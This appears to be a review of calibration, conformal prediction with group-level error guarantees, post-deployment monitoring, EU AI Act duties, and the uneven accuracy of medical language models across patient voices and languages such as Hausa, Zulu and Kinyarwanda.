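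4. It draws ten versions of $A$ and $B$ from normal distributions centred on the trained values, with variance $P^{-1}$.
5. For each new question, it averages the probabilities from the ten versions. Where they disagree, the average is less extreme, so confidence falls.

This reduced FLAME's ECE from 0.204 to 0.064. Clients send nothing extra to the server, but fitting took about four minutes per client, and using ten versions makes each prediction roughly ten times slower. Most of the benefit doesn't depend on the rest of FLAME, since the same step brought the other methods to between 0.079 and 0.086. Those figures are slightly optimistic, because for each client Xiang and colleagues kept whichever result, with or without Laplace, was better on the test data. The gain was smaller with a newer base model, Qwen3-1.7B, where FLAME had an ECE of 0.086, compared with 0.118 for federated averaging.

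Temperature scaling is a much simpler alternative, but it needs examples that the model hasn't trained on. When Xiang and colleagues fitted the temperature to the training examples, the personal adapters' ECE stayed at about 0.2, probably because the adapters had nearly memorised those examples after 100 passes. Fitting it to 50 held-out examples per client reduced FedLEASE's ECE to 0.087. A client that can spare 50 labelled examples can therefore get much of the benefit by adjusting a single number.

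A client with 20 examples can't spare 50, so a method that needs only training data would be most valuable for such a client. With 20 examples instead of 600, $T$ in the formula for $P$ is 30 times smaller, so the sampled adapters vary more and the model becomes less confident, as it should. But the experiments did not test this, because every client had 600 training examples and 100 test examples. With 20 examples, the estimates of $\Omega$, $\Lambda$ and $\alpha$ would be much rougher, and the bell curve might no longer describe the plausible adapters well.

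The experiments did not measure AUROC or answer rates either. Averaging several versions of a model can change how its answers rank by confidence, which Platt scaling can't do. The Laplace step might therefore improve deferral as well as calibration, but it could also leave the ranking unchanged.

Small clients would have trouble checking their own calibration in any case, because ECE counts random deviations in every bin as errors. If a model is perfectly calibrated and 80% accurate, and its answers spread evenly over five bins, its ECE on 100 test questions will be about 0.07 by chance alone. So FLAME's 0.064 may be close to the lowest value this test could show, and the differences between the methods with Laplace may mean little. With 20 questions, the ECE expected by chance rises to about 0.16. Pooling the clinics' counts would reduce the noise, but overconfidence at one clinic could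 then cancel underconfidence at another.

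## Error guarantees by group and monitoring after deployment

A client that defers its least confident answers needs a confidence threshold. Conformal prediction uses held-out cases to set one that keeps errors below a chosen rate, even if the model's confidence scores are poor. But the basic version limits only the average error over all users, so the error rate for a small group can be far higher.

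### Returning a set of answers

Split conformal prediction, the common version that Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Procedure*, replaces the model's single answer with a set of plausible ones. For a 90% target it works as follows:

1. The client sets aside $n$ labelled cases that the model has not trained on.
2. It gives each case a score, for example one minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. A high score means that the model did badly.
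3. It sorts the scores and takes the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $q$, where $k = \lceil 0.9\,(n+1) \rceil$. With 99 cases, that is the 90th.
4. For a new case, it returns every answer whose score would be at most $q$.

If $q$ is 0.85, the set contains every answer to which the model assigns a probability of at least 15%. When the model assigns 60% to pneumonia, 25% to bronchitis and 10% to asthma, the clinician sees pneumonia and bronchitis.

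Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $n+1$ scores. The probability that it is among the $k$ lowest is therefore at least $k/(n+1)$, which is 90% or slightly more. A weak model has the same coverage as a strong one but needs larger sets.

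This guarantee applies to the average across all users. If coverage is 92% for nine tenths of a clinic's patients and 72% for the rest, overall coverage is $0.9 \times 92 + 0.1 \times 72 = 90\%$, which is the guaranteed level, but the smaller group's prediction sets miss the right answer 3.5 times as often as the larger group's.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, found such gaps in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease markers, where the method returns ranges of values instead of sets of answers. With a 90% target and one overall threshold, the ranges contained the true value for only 82.5% of 40 visits by patients with severe symptoms. The abstract reports that overall thresholds fell short for high-risk subgroups in 57 of 68 combinations of subgroup, model and target. But the paper defines a shortfall as coverage more than one point below the target,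 and its detailed results include at least 12 combinations without one, so the correct count is at most 56. The 57 probably also include failures of separate thresholds.

### A separate threshold for each group

One remedy, called Mondrian conformal prediction, is to repeat the procedure within each group, using only that group's held-out cases. This guarantees 90% coverage for every group on average over possible held-out samples, but a client has only one sample. The coverage it actually gets follows a beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. At a 90% target, the standard deviation is about 6 points with 20 held-out cases and about 1 point with 1,000. A group with 20 cases has a 7% chance of coverage below 80%.

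With fewer than nine cases, or fewer than 19 at a 95% target, step 3 requires a higher score than any in the sample. Only a set containing every possible answer then guarantees the target coverage. Zhong and colleagues used the highest observed score instead, which keeps the ranges finite but limits coverage to $n/(n+1)$. Separate thresholds are meant to protect small groups, but they can leave them much worse off. For patients with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, separate thresholds at a 95% target covered only 57.8% of visits, compared with 95.6% for the single overall threshold.

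To fix this, Zhong and colleagues reused held-out scores from other splits of the data and set a floor based on the overall threshold. Coverage for these patients rose to 93.3%, but the ranges more than doubled in width.

Separate thresholds also require the client to know each person's group. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning a few typical patterns of scores and treating each case as a weighted mix of them. Cases with similar patterns then share calibration data without group labels, so the method would be suitable when nobody has recorded people's dialects. The paper reports smaller gaps between subgroups, but its formal guarantee still covers only the population as a whole.

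### Error limits for a hierarchy of groups

A system that sends a single reply needs a limit on wrong answers, not a set. Conformal risk control chooses the confidence threshold for deferral with such a limit in mind. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, extend it to groups within groups:

1. The client arranges its users or questions in a tree, with everyone at the top, subjects below, and levels of difficulty within each subject.
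2. Starting at the bottom, it looks for the loosest threshold at which it can be confident that no more than 10% of a group's answered questions are wrong.
3. It removes the questions that the small groups' thresholds let through and sets the larger group's threshold on those that remain, since these are the ones it will have to handle.
4. For a new question, the system tries the most specific threshold first, then the broader ones, and defers if the question passes none of them.

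Many groups mean many chances to be wrong. If a client is 95% confident about each of 20 groups, it should be prepared for one of them to exceed the limit. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of failure by the number of groups. When a group's answers in the held-out data contain no errors at all, the upper bound on its error rate is

$$1 - \delta^{1/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of answered questions and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. Proving an error rate below 10% takes 29 error-free answers for a single group, 44 for each of five groups and 67 for each of 57.

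Salem and colleagues tested the method on 500 random splits of science exam questions. A trial failed if more than 10% of the answers given to test questions were wrong.

| Model | Answer rate, one threshold | Failed trials | Answer rate, hierarchy | Failed trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 11.0% | 47.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 9.0% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 9.4% | 8.4% | 3.0% |

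The hierarchy prevented most failures by deferring far more questions than necessary. Only 1.8% of Qwen's answers were wrong, well below the 10% limit. Without the Bonferroni correction, Qwen answered 58.4% of the questions and still never failed. On a harder test with 57 subjects, removing the correction raised the failure rate from 0.6% to 14.0%, but the model answered less than 2% of the questions with or without it.

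Group thresholds helped most when the mix of questions changed. Salem and colleagues set the thresholds using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then made half of the test questions hard. With one threshold, Qwen failed in 47% of trials and Llama in 32%, but neither failed in any trial when each difficulty level had its own threshold. The difficulty levels were based on the model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the effect, but when they were based on another model's confidence, the failure rates were still 31% and 36% with one threshold and 2% with separate ones.

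None of these groups were groups of people. The fallback in step 4 also leaves the smallest groups, such as speakers of a rare dialect, without a guarantee of their own. A group too small for its own threshold uses the broader one, which limits only the average error of everyone who falls back on it.

### Removing false claims from long answers

Answers to medical questions often contain a dozen claims, some of them false. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter called MACI that removes doubtful claims. Three language models estimate the probability that each claim is true, and MACI combines their estimates. It then keeps claims, from most to least probable, as long as the product of their probabilities stays above a threshold. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90, the products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and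 0.83, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps three claims. Each group has its own threshold, set on held-out answers so that, say, 90% of the group's filtered answers contain no false claim.

On medical questions, the target was to leave no false claims in 80% of answers. An earlier method with one threshold achieved this for 84% of low-risk answers but only 73% of high-risk ones, while MACI achieved 79% and 80%. MACI also kept 71% of all claims, compared with 6% for the earlier method. Most of that improvement comes from multiplying the probabilities, whereas the earlier method used only the most convincing false claim. When Noh and colleagues gave both methods the same probabilities, MACI still kept 58–71% of claims and the earlier method kept 6–7%.

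"Risk" here depends on features of the text, such as its length and the use of words like "always". Another language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, labeled the claims as true or false by comparing them with reference answers, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those labels.

Noh and colleagues also tried pooling similar groups in a setting with 24 groups. Pooling made the results for individual groups less variable but moved their average further from the target. This trade-off may be sensible for a client with a few cases in each of many dialects, though it gives up the strict guarantee for each group.

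Equal guarantees still left users with unequal amounts of information. At a 90% target, MACI kept 52% of the claims in low-risk answers and 41% in high-risk ones. An empty answer contains no false claims, so a method can meet its target for a group by removing most of the claims from that group's answers.

### Equal coverage and unequal help

When a person makes the final decision, a prediction set that contains the right answer may still be too large to help. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 600 paid participants, who had to recognise occupations from photographs or short biographies, or emotions from voice recordings. Some participants got no help, some saw sets based on one overall threshold, and others saw sets based on a separate threshold for each group.

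Separate thresholds made the benefit less equal in all three tasks. For voice recordings, sets from a single threshold raised the odds of a correct answer by 34% for women's voices and 36% for men's. Sets from separate thresholds raised them by 43% for women's voices and 12% for men's. Separate thresholds had equalised coverage by giving larger sets to the group on which the model was less accurate, and larger sets helped people less.

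Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with language models in place of the participants. For the biographies (a data set called BiosBias), the decisions came from GPT-4o-mini:

| | Women, one threshold | Men, one threshold | Women, separate | Men, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% | 90.1% |
| Average set size | 1.65 | 1.70 | 1.56 | 2.03 |
| Sets with one answer | 62% | 60% | 65% | 29% |
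| Accuracy of the decision | 82.6% | 78.9% | 83.0% | 79.1% |

Half as many of the men's sets contained a single answer, but accuracy on men's biographies barely changed. That accuracy was 77.6% without any sets, so the sets did little for men in either case. The harm was much clearer on the emotion task, where another model, GPT-4o-audio-preview, made the decisions. Separate thresholds raised accuracy for women's voices from 44.8% to 50.6% and lowered it for men's from 43.8% to 38.6%, widening the gap from 1 percentage point to 12.

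The language models are an imperfect substitute for people because, in most conditions, they chose an answer from the set more often than people did. Liu and colleagues adjusted their measure of unfairness for this difference. Without the adjustment, the single threshold looked less fair than separate thresholds on the biographies, the opposite of the result with people.

Both papers recommend aiming for equal set sizes instead of equal coverage. To get closer to this, Liu and colleagues group the possible answers by difficulty and give each cluster its own threshold, which is the same for men and women. Compared with a single threshold, this raised overall accuracy for emotions from 44.3% to 46.2% and kept the accuracy gap at 1.3 points. On the biographies, it reduced the gap from 3.8 to 2.5 points, but it did so by lowering accuracy for both groups, and more for women than for men.

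Equal set sizes don't guarantee equal benefits either. In Cresswell and colleagues' experiment, a third method produced sets for men's and women's biographies that differed in average size by only 0.01. It raised the odds of a correct answer by 91% for women's biographies and 42% for men's, the least equal result of the three methods.

The better target depends on how people use the set. A doctor who treats the set as a suggestion may benefit most from a short one. If a clerk may choose only from the listed options, coverage matters more, because a set without the right answer guarantees a mistake. A model that understands AAE less well will leave out the right answer more often if its sets for AAE speakers have to be as short as everyone else's. Clients can also test the accuracy of the final decisions for each group, rather than rely on either measure alone.

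### What to track for each group

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the held-out ones. A new clinic, a different prompt or an update to the base model can break this assumption. Four quantities help to detect the change:

| Quantity, for each group | When it is available | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | At once | It can hold steady while the answers get worse |
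| Average confidence | At once | An overconfident model can stay confident |
| Share of answers that staff override | When staff review them | Busy staff may accept wrong answers |
| Error rate in audited answers | After an expert has checked them | A small group has few audits |

When Salem and colleagues changed the prompt to ask Qwen for step-by-step reasoning but kept the old threshold, the error rate among answered questions rose from 7.3% to 20.3% and the answer rate fell from 86.9% to 67.4%. A client would have seen the drop in the answer rate immediately, but might have taken it for extra caution. A new threshold lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but it also lowered the answer rate further, to 36.0%.

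A sudden rise or fall in the answer rate is therefore a reason to check the answers. Suppose a clinic's model normally answers 60% of messages in AAE and the rate falls to 50% in a month with 200 such messages. The standard error is about 3.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But tracking four quantities for ten groups means 40 comparisons a month, and at the usual 5% level about two would be false alarms. Stricter limits or a second month of data would reduce that number.

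### Detecting drift when labels arrive late

The correct label may not be known until months later, when a patient returns or a court decides. Simple cases usually close first, so the earliest labels make the model look better than it is. One remedy is to have an expert check a random sample of recent answers without waiting for the outcome. The other is to group the late labels by the month in which the model answered, and to compare results between months only after the same waiting time.

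With few audits a month, monthly error rates are too noisy to compare, and a running total works better. If $x_t$ is 1 when audited answer $t$ is wrong and 0 when it is right, the total is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 0.1)$$

A CUSUM chart keeps a running total that adds 0.9 for each wrong answer and subtracts 0.1 for each right one. At an error rate of 5% the total tends to drift back to zero, while at 15% it tends to rise. If the alarm is set at 3, a rise to 15% takes about 50 audits to detect, and false alarms at 5% are on average more than a thousand audits apart. For a group with five audits a month, detection would take most of a year.

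A client without labels can also compensate for a change in the mix of cases. Noh and colleagues estimated how the frequency of each kind of question had changed and resampled the held-out answers to match. The target was for 80% of answers to contain no false claims. Harder questions had reduced this share to 65% in the medium-risk group, and resampling raised it to 84%. In the high-risk group, however, the share went from 77% to 75% with resampling. Resampling also can't help if the same message now needs a different answer, for example because a guideline has changed.

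### How many audits a small group needs

By the formula above, 29 audits without an error show with 95% confidence that a group's error rate is below 10%, and 59 show that it is below 5%. But a model with a true error rate of 5% has only a 23% chance of making no errors in 29 audits. To have an 80% chance of showing that such a model's error rate is below 10%, the client needs about 180 audits.

If AAE speakers send 5% of the messages, a random sample would need about 3,600 audits to include 180 of theirs. Sampling each group separately takes far fewer audits, and the client can weight the results to calculate the overall error rate. The client also has to audit some deferred questions to find out whether a threshold is withholding right answers from one group more than another, as in the example with two groups.

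Setting a new threshold takes a similar number of labels. Salem and colleagues moved Llama from one test to another and set thresholds using only labelled questions from the new test. With 25 labelled questions, they could not justify letting the model answer anything. With 50, the model answered 28% of questions, with 100 it answered 56%, and with 500, 70%.

### Sharing thresholds and alarms across clients

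Few clinics have 180 audited messages from AAE speakers, but a federation might. Clients can pool their calibration the same way they pool test results, by sending counts instead of records. The server sends a list of possible thresholds, each client reports how many of its held-out scores fall below each one, and the server adds the counts to find the 90% point. If ten hospitals have 20 AAE cases each, pooling reduces the standard deviation of coverage from about 6 points to about 2.

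The pooled threshold guarantees 90% for AAE speakers across the federation, but not at each hospital. It also assumes that a score means the same thing at every hospital, which is doubtful when each has a personal model. A hospital could start with the pooled threshold and move towards its own threshold as it collects labels.

The server can combine audited errors in the same way, but a federation should run two kinds of alarm. An alarm on the pooled total for each group would quickly detect a faulty update to the shared model. An alarm on a separate total for each client is slower but can detect a problem at a single hospital.

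### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires some testing and monitoring of this kind for high-risk systems. These include systems that grade students, help judges interpret the law or triage emergency patients, and many medical devices. Providers, the companies or institutions that develop a system or have it developed and put it into use under their own name, have these duties:

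- **Data.** They must examine their data for biases likely to harm people's health or rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to reduce them. The data must suit the people and places for which they intend the system.
- **Testing and documentation.** They must test the system against measures chosen in advance. The technical documentation must state its accuracy for the specific groups on which it is meant to be used, and the instructions must do so where appropriate.
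- **Monitoring.** They must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and report serious incidents.

Deployers, such as hospitals and schools that use the system, must monitor it according to the instructions, tell the provider about risks and assign trained people to oversee it. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Local fine-tuning could count as such a modification, depending on how much it changes the system and whether the original provider planned for it.

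The Act does not set a maximum gap between groups, a minimum number of audits, or a list of dialects that providers must test. A provider could report accuracy for men and women without testing AAE or Bavarian, unless the system's intended users or a known risk made dialect relevant.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *National Law Review*, July 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in schools and courts, and from August 2, 2028 to systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

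## Medicine

Most tests of medical language models use exam questions that doctors wrote in English. Patients describe illness differently from doctors, and many don't speak English. Several recent studies measure how much accuracy models lose when the wording or language changes.

### The same illness in a patient's words

In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) took 1,000 cases from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, and had a language model retell each one three ways. One version kept the doctor's voice. In a "socioeconomic" version the patient also talked about money and work, and in a "cultural" version about family and tradition, often in metaphors. A second model checked that every fact from the original case was still there. Three physicians reviewed 300 of the retellings and found no missing facts.

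Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters answered 63.5% of the questions correctly when they were phrased in a doctor's voice, 54.6% in a patient's socioeconomic voice and 53.1% in a patient's cultural voice. All twelve did worse in both patient voices than in the doctor's. In one case, a patient with frontotemporal dementia says "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of 11 models chose the right diagnosis in the doctor's voice. In the patient's voice, only two did, and eight chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes the visual hallucinations the patient had denied.

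The patient's voice may not explain all of the lost accuracy. The patient versions were more than twice as long, used the first person and usually added details such as a home remedy, and the model that wrote them ran with more randomness. Neither length nor added detail predicted the loss, and a missing age explained only a little of it. In 84 socioeconomic versions, the retelling model pasted the whole original case after the patient's story, and accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than in the doctor's voice. A longer story can evidently mislead even a model that has all the original sentences. But Singh and colleagues did not produce a neutral version of the same length, written with the same randomness, and no patients judged whether the voices sounded real.

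Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking narrowed the gap by 14%, but only because accuracy in the doctor's voice fell. Having a model rewrite the patient's account as a clinical case and then answer from the rewrite worked better. Among the 11 models that could do this, the gap shrank from 9.8 to 4.7 points, mainly because accuracy in the patient voices rose from 54.7% to 58.6%. However, 34% of these rewrites gave an age that the patient had not stated in numbers, and it was typically off by eight years. Between 19% and 29% contained an invented vital sign, laboratory value or dose. Clinics that use such rewrites should therefore also show clinicians the patient's own words.

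### Hausa answers and Nigerian guidelines

In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and in Hausa, a language spoken by tens of millions of people in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. One question asks whether a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months may stop treatment. The right answer is no, because treatment takes six months and stopping early encourages drug resistance.

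In a study by Gabriel and colleagues, two fluent Hausa speakers, neither of them a clinician, independently scored 128 model answers against Nigeria's national treatment guidelines. A correct answer got 2 points, a partially correct one 1, a wrong or unintelligible one 0, and a harmful one −1. Five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on a clinic's own computer, averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. A frontier model accessed through Google's Gemini service averaged 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa. The researchers attribute the low Hausa scores to the small models, since the large one can answer in Hausa.

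That comparison rests on only eight answers from the frontier model, because five models answering 12 questions in two languages account for the other 120. The published averages for each disease match exactly if those eight were answers to the four tuberculosis questions in each language. Some of the frontier model's other calls had failed with service errors. On tuberculosis alone, the small models' averages work out to 1.60 in English and 0.05 in Hausa, so the difference between them and the frontier model is still large. But four Hausa answers about one disease can't establish that a model is safe. Even if none of the four were harmful, the true rate of harmful answers could be as high as 53% (95% upper bound, $1 - 0.05^{1/4}$).

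An average near zero also combines very different failures. MedGemma 4B, a medical model, timed out on most Hausa prompts. Llama 3.1 answered a substantial minority of them in Swahili, an unrelated language, and Qwen2.5 often gave harmful advice. The raters agreed fairly well on correctness (Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on harm (0.22), because one counted garbled replies to emergencies as harmful and the other mostly didn't. Gabriel and colleagues then counted garbled or evasive replies as harmful only in emergencies, which lowered the small models' share of harmful Hausa answers from 38% to 25%. The share in English was 5%.

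### Fourteen models in nine languages

In *HealMed* (2026), Chen, Gao and colleagues selected 1,000 medical questions in English and machine-translated them into eight languages. Two bilingual medical experts checked each translation. Fourteen models answered 600 of the questions, which had fixed answer options.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the six tests that made up those 600 questions. The gap is the difference between the mean for six higher-resource languages, including English, and the mean for Thai, Swahili and Zulu.

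| Model | English | Thai | Swahili | Zulu | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 83.6 | 82.7 | 78.6 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 81.8 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 30.3 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.8 | 65.4 | 61.3 | 49.8 | 9.7 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 76.9 | 68.2 | 60.7 | 41.0 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.0 | 70.4 | 45.3 | 25.7 | 26.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B (medical) | 80.7 | 77.9 | 56.9 | 43.9 | 18.6 |

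Qwen3-32B was the most accurate open model overall, but it scored 21.7 points lower in the lower-resource languages than in the higher-resource ones, where its mean was 80.3%. Nearly all of that gap came from Swahili and Zulu, since its score in Thai was about the same as its higher-resource mean. The five commercial models had gaps of 1.9 to 5.5 points.

Some of the accuracy lost in Zulu probably comes from failures to follow the answer format rather than from gaps in medical knowledge. The models had to reply with a single letter. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B got 1.3% right on one of the Zulu tests, far below chance, so most of its replies can't have been valid letters. A clinic couldn't use such replies either, but the problem may be easier to fix than missing medical knowledge.

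Ten models also wrote free-text answers to the other 400 questions, and another language model graded the answers. GPT-5.4 scored about the same in both groups of languages. Across all ten models, the grader flagged wrong or misleading medical terms in 50% of Swahili answers and 64% of Zulu ones. But medical experts checked the grader only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, and not in Swahili or Zulu, the languages with the worst results. They checked 45 answers in each language, and in Japanese the grader's scores hardly agreed with theirs.

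The experts' corrections to the translations also moved accuracy on the fixed-option questions up or down, by an average of 3.8 points in Swahili, 4.9 in Thai and 5.8 in Zulu. A clinic that tests a model on machine-translated questions could therefore easily misjudge a gap of five points.

### Smaller losses in French and Kinyarwanda

Model performance drops less from English to French than from English to Hausa or Zulu, which have far less text available. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 180 short cases from 16 specialties in French and English. Two physicians scored each diagnosis and the reasoning behind it on an 18-point scale. Four models scored 0.37 to 0.91 points higher in English, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored about the same in both languages.

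Most of the loss was in the reasoning, where models failed, for example, to mention other possible diagnoses. Accuracy of the final diagnosis dropped significantly only for Llama-3.1-405B, which got full marks for it in 68% of ratings in English and 63% in French. The result for o3 is hard to interpret because its median score was 18 out of 18 in both languages, which leaves little room to detect a difference. The physicians agreed only moderately on overall scores, and each model answered each case only once. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

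In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. For about 500 of these questions, experts rated answers from five models and from local clinicians. Four of the models scored an average of 0.15 points lower on a five-point scale in Kinyarwanda than in English, but still higher than the clinicians. The fifth, the medical model Meditron-70B, produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda.

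The questions differed between the two languages, so the loss of 0.15 may partly reflect how hard they were. The experts also seemed to prefer the models' longer answers. Local doctors scored well for leaving out irrelevant material but poorly for omitting important information. A health worker with a patient waiting might still prefer a short answer.

### Does medical training narrow the gap?

*HealMed* offers the best test of this because it includes two medical models and their general base models. MedGemma is based on Gemma 3, and HuatuoGPT-o1 on Qwen2.5. Medical training had opposite effects on the two models' performance gaps.

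MedGemma was 6.1 points more accurate than Gemma in English, about equal in Swahili and 8.8 points worse in Zulu. Roughly two thirds of the loss in Zulu came from a single test on which MedGemma scored worse than random guessing, so its training may have damaged its ability to follow Zulu instructions more than its medical knowledge. HuatuoGPT-o1 gained 3.7 points over Qwen2.5 in English, 11.6 in Swahili and 18.2 in Zulu. But Qwen2.5 scored worse than random guessing on some Zulu tests, so HuatuoGPT-o1 may simply have been better at answering in the required format.

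Other studies give no reason to expect medical models to be more robust. The two medical models in the Hausa study did no better in Hausa than general models of similar size, and often did worse. MedGemma 4B had the second-largest loss of the twelve models tested on patients' own words. BioMistral, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, scored about half as much as the general models on the French and English cases, and scored 0.78 points lower in French than in English. None of these studies compared a medical model with the general model it was built from, so the effect of medical training can't be separated from the effects of size, age or base model. A clinic would need to test a medical model in the languages its patients speak before assuming it works better than a general one.

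### Is it the language or the model?

Language alone can't explain the gap. On the same questions, GPT-5.4 scores less than six points lower in Zulu than in English, while Qwen3-32B scores more than 51 points lower. The four general models in Rwanda also did well in Kinyarwanda.

Model size is a poor predictor of these performance gaps. Qwen2.5, with 72 billion parameters, has a gap nearly three times that of Gemma, with 27 billion. In the French study, Llama-3.1-405B's performance fell slightly more than that of BioMistral, which has 7 billion parameters. Singh and colleagues found no relation between size and performance loss among their twelve models, although twelve are too few to rule out a moderate one. In the Hausa study, Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, scored 0.67 in Hausa and was the only small model that remained consistently coherent. The amount of training data in a language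 probably matters more than the number of parameters.

Accuracy still depends on the language. Averaged over the 14 models in *HealMed*, it was 5.9 points lower in Thai than in English, 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. Accuracy is therefore lowest when a weak model is used in a low-resource language, and poor clinics without reliable internet are the most likely to have this combination.

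A clinic may be unable to use a better model because it lacks a stable connection or cannot send patients' data to a company abroad. It would then have to pick the small model that does best in its own language and use it only for tasks on which that model passes a local test. Price is a lesser obstacle. In Rwanda, an answer in Kinyarwanda cost $0.0044 on average, about a quarter more than in English, mainly because Kinyarwanda needs more tokens.

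### What hospitals gain from training together

Clinics could also improve a small model by training it together. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, where the task was to mark problems, treatments, tests and drugs in English clinical notes. They treated three collections of notes as separate sites: MIMIC-III (intensive care notes), MTSamples (sample medical transcripts) and UTP (notes from a Texas physicians' group). The sites trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B, and the table gives F1 scores on each site's own test notes.

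| Training | MIMIC-III | MTSamples | UTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated, two sites | 0.850 | 0.866 | not included |
| Federated, three sites | 0.803 | 0.862 | 0.898 |
| Pooled data, two sites | 0.856 | 0.870 | not included |
| Pooled data, three sites | 0.840 | 0.867 | 0.909 |

When the third site joined, the MIMIC-III score fell by 4.7 points. It fell by only 1.6 points when the data were pooled, so federated averaging seems to have caused most of the drop. The MTSamples score barely fell.

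The study reports large gains over training at a single site, but its single-site baseline averages the scores of models from all the sites on each test. The baseline for MIMIC-III, for example, includes a model trained only on MTSamples. A hospital needs to know whether the shared model beats the one it could train on its own notes, and these averages can't show that.

The clearest benefit was for a site with almost no labelled data. On 291 sentences from four patients at Yale New Haven Health, the three-site model had an F1 score of 0.730, compared with 0.397 for Llama without clinical fine-tuning. Four patients are too few to judge how well the model would work across the hospital, but the gain is large enough that such a model would be a good starting point for a new site.

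The method's weighting could harm unusual hospitals. In addition to the usual weighting by size, the server tests each hospital's update on five sample notes and gives more weight to updates that fit them. A small clinic whose notes look nothing like those five would therefore lose influence both because it is small and because its update fits the samples poorly.

*Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* (2026) does compare each hospital with its own local model. The smaller hospitals gained more from federated training:

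| Hospital | Patients | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 98 | 8.4 points |
| VA Long Beach | 160 | 9.5 points |
| Hungary | 205 | 6.5 points |
| Cleveland | 242 | 3.8 points |

This fits the earlier argument that a client with little data should rely more on a shared model. However, the study simulated a federation that predicts heart disease, and it did not involve language models, dialects or languages. Its results are also noisy, since even a test on all 98 Swiss patients would have a standard error of about four percentage points at 80% accuracy, and the actual test set was probably smaller.

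### Testing a model before patients use it

A clinic should test a model on the questions its own patients and staff ask. The Rwandan study shows one way to collect them. Health workers recorded typical cases in Kinyarwanda, nurses rejected incomplete ones, and linguists checked the transcripts and translations. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 local cases. Panels of physicians rated the answers for accuracy, safety, communication and fit with local conditions, without knowing who had written them.

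Written cases leave out much of what happens in a consultation. In *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) therefore planned to record real conversations between Rwandan health workers and patients. A clinic can similarly run a model silently for a few weeks, so staff can compare its answers with the care patients received before anyone acts on those answers.

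The test should count dangerous errors separately. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and leaves the other 20 unanswered. Another answers 90 correctly but recommends a dangerous dose in five of its ten errors. The second is more accurate, but the first is safer if a nurse sees every question it leaves unanswered. The Hausa study also suggests writing a definition of harm before the test, with examples of emergencies, so that raters don't have to decide what counts as harm afterwards.

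In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration recommended that makers of AI-enabled medical devices report performance for subgroups, such as patients of different ages, sexes and races, and encouraged them to plan for monitoring after release. The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models recommends independent audits once a model is in wide use, with published results for different types of user, such as by age, race or disability. These examples do not include language, so a developer could report results for all of them without testing the model in languages such as Hausa.

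Expert monitoring can also cost more than the model itself. In Rwanda, experts received $9.17 per assessment. The country has about 60,000 community health workers, and Rutunda and colleagues estimate that checking one question per worker per working day would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of that price. Auditing a sample would be far cheaper. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* explores using a language model to grade the Rwandan answers instead. The Japanese results in *HealMed* suggest that clinics should compare such a grader with human experts separately in each language.

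### Deferral when no clinician speaks the language

*L2D-Clinical* (2026) defers difficult clinical notes to a second model, from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. To learn when to defer, the system needs labelled examples, which a small clinic may not have. Notes also leave the hospital unless it runs the second model itself. The second model would add little protection if it understood the patient's language no better than the first.

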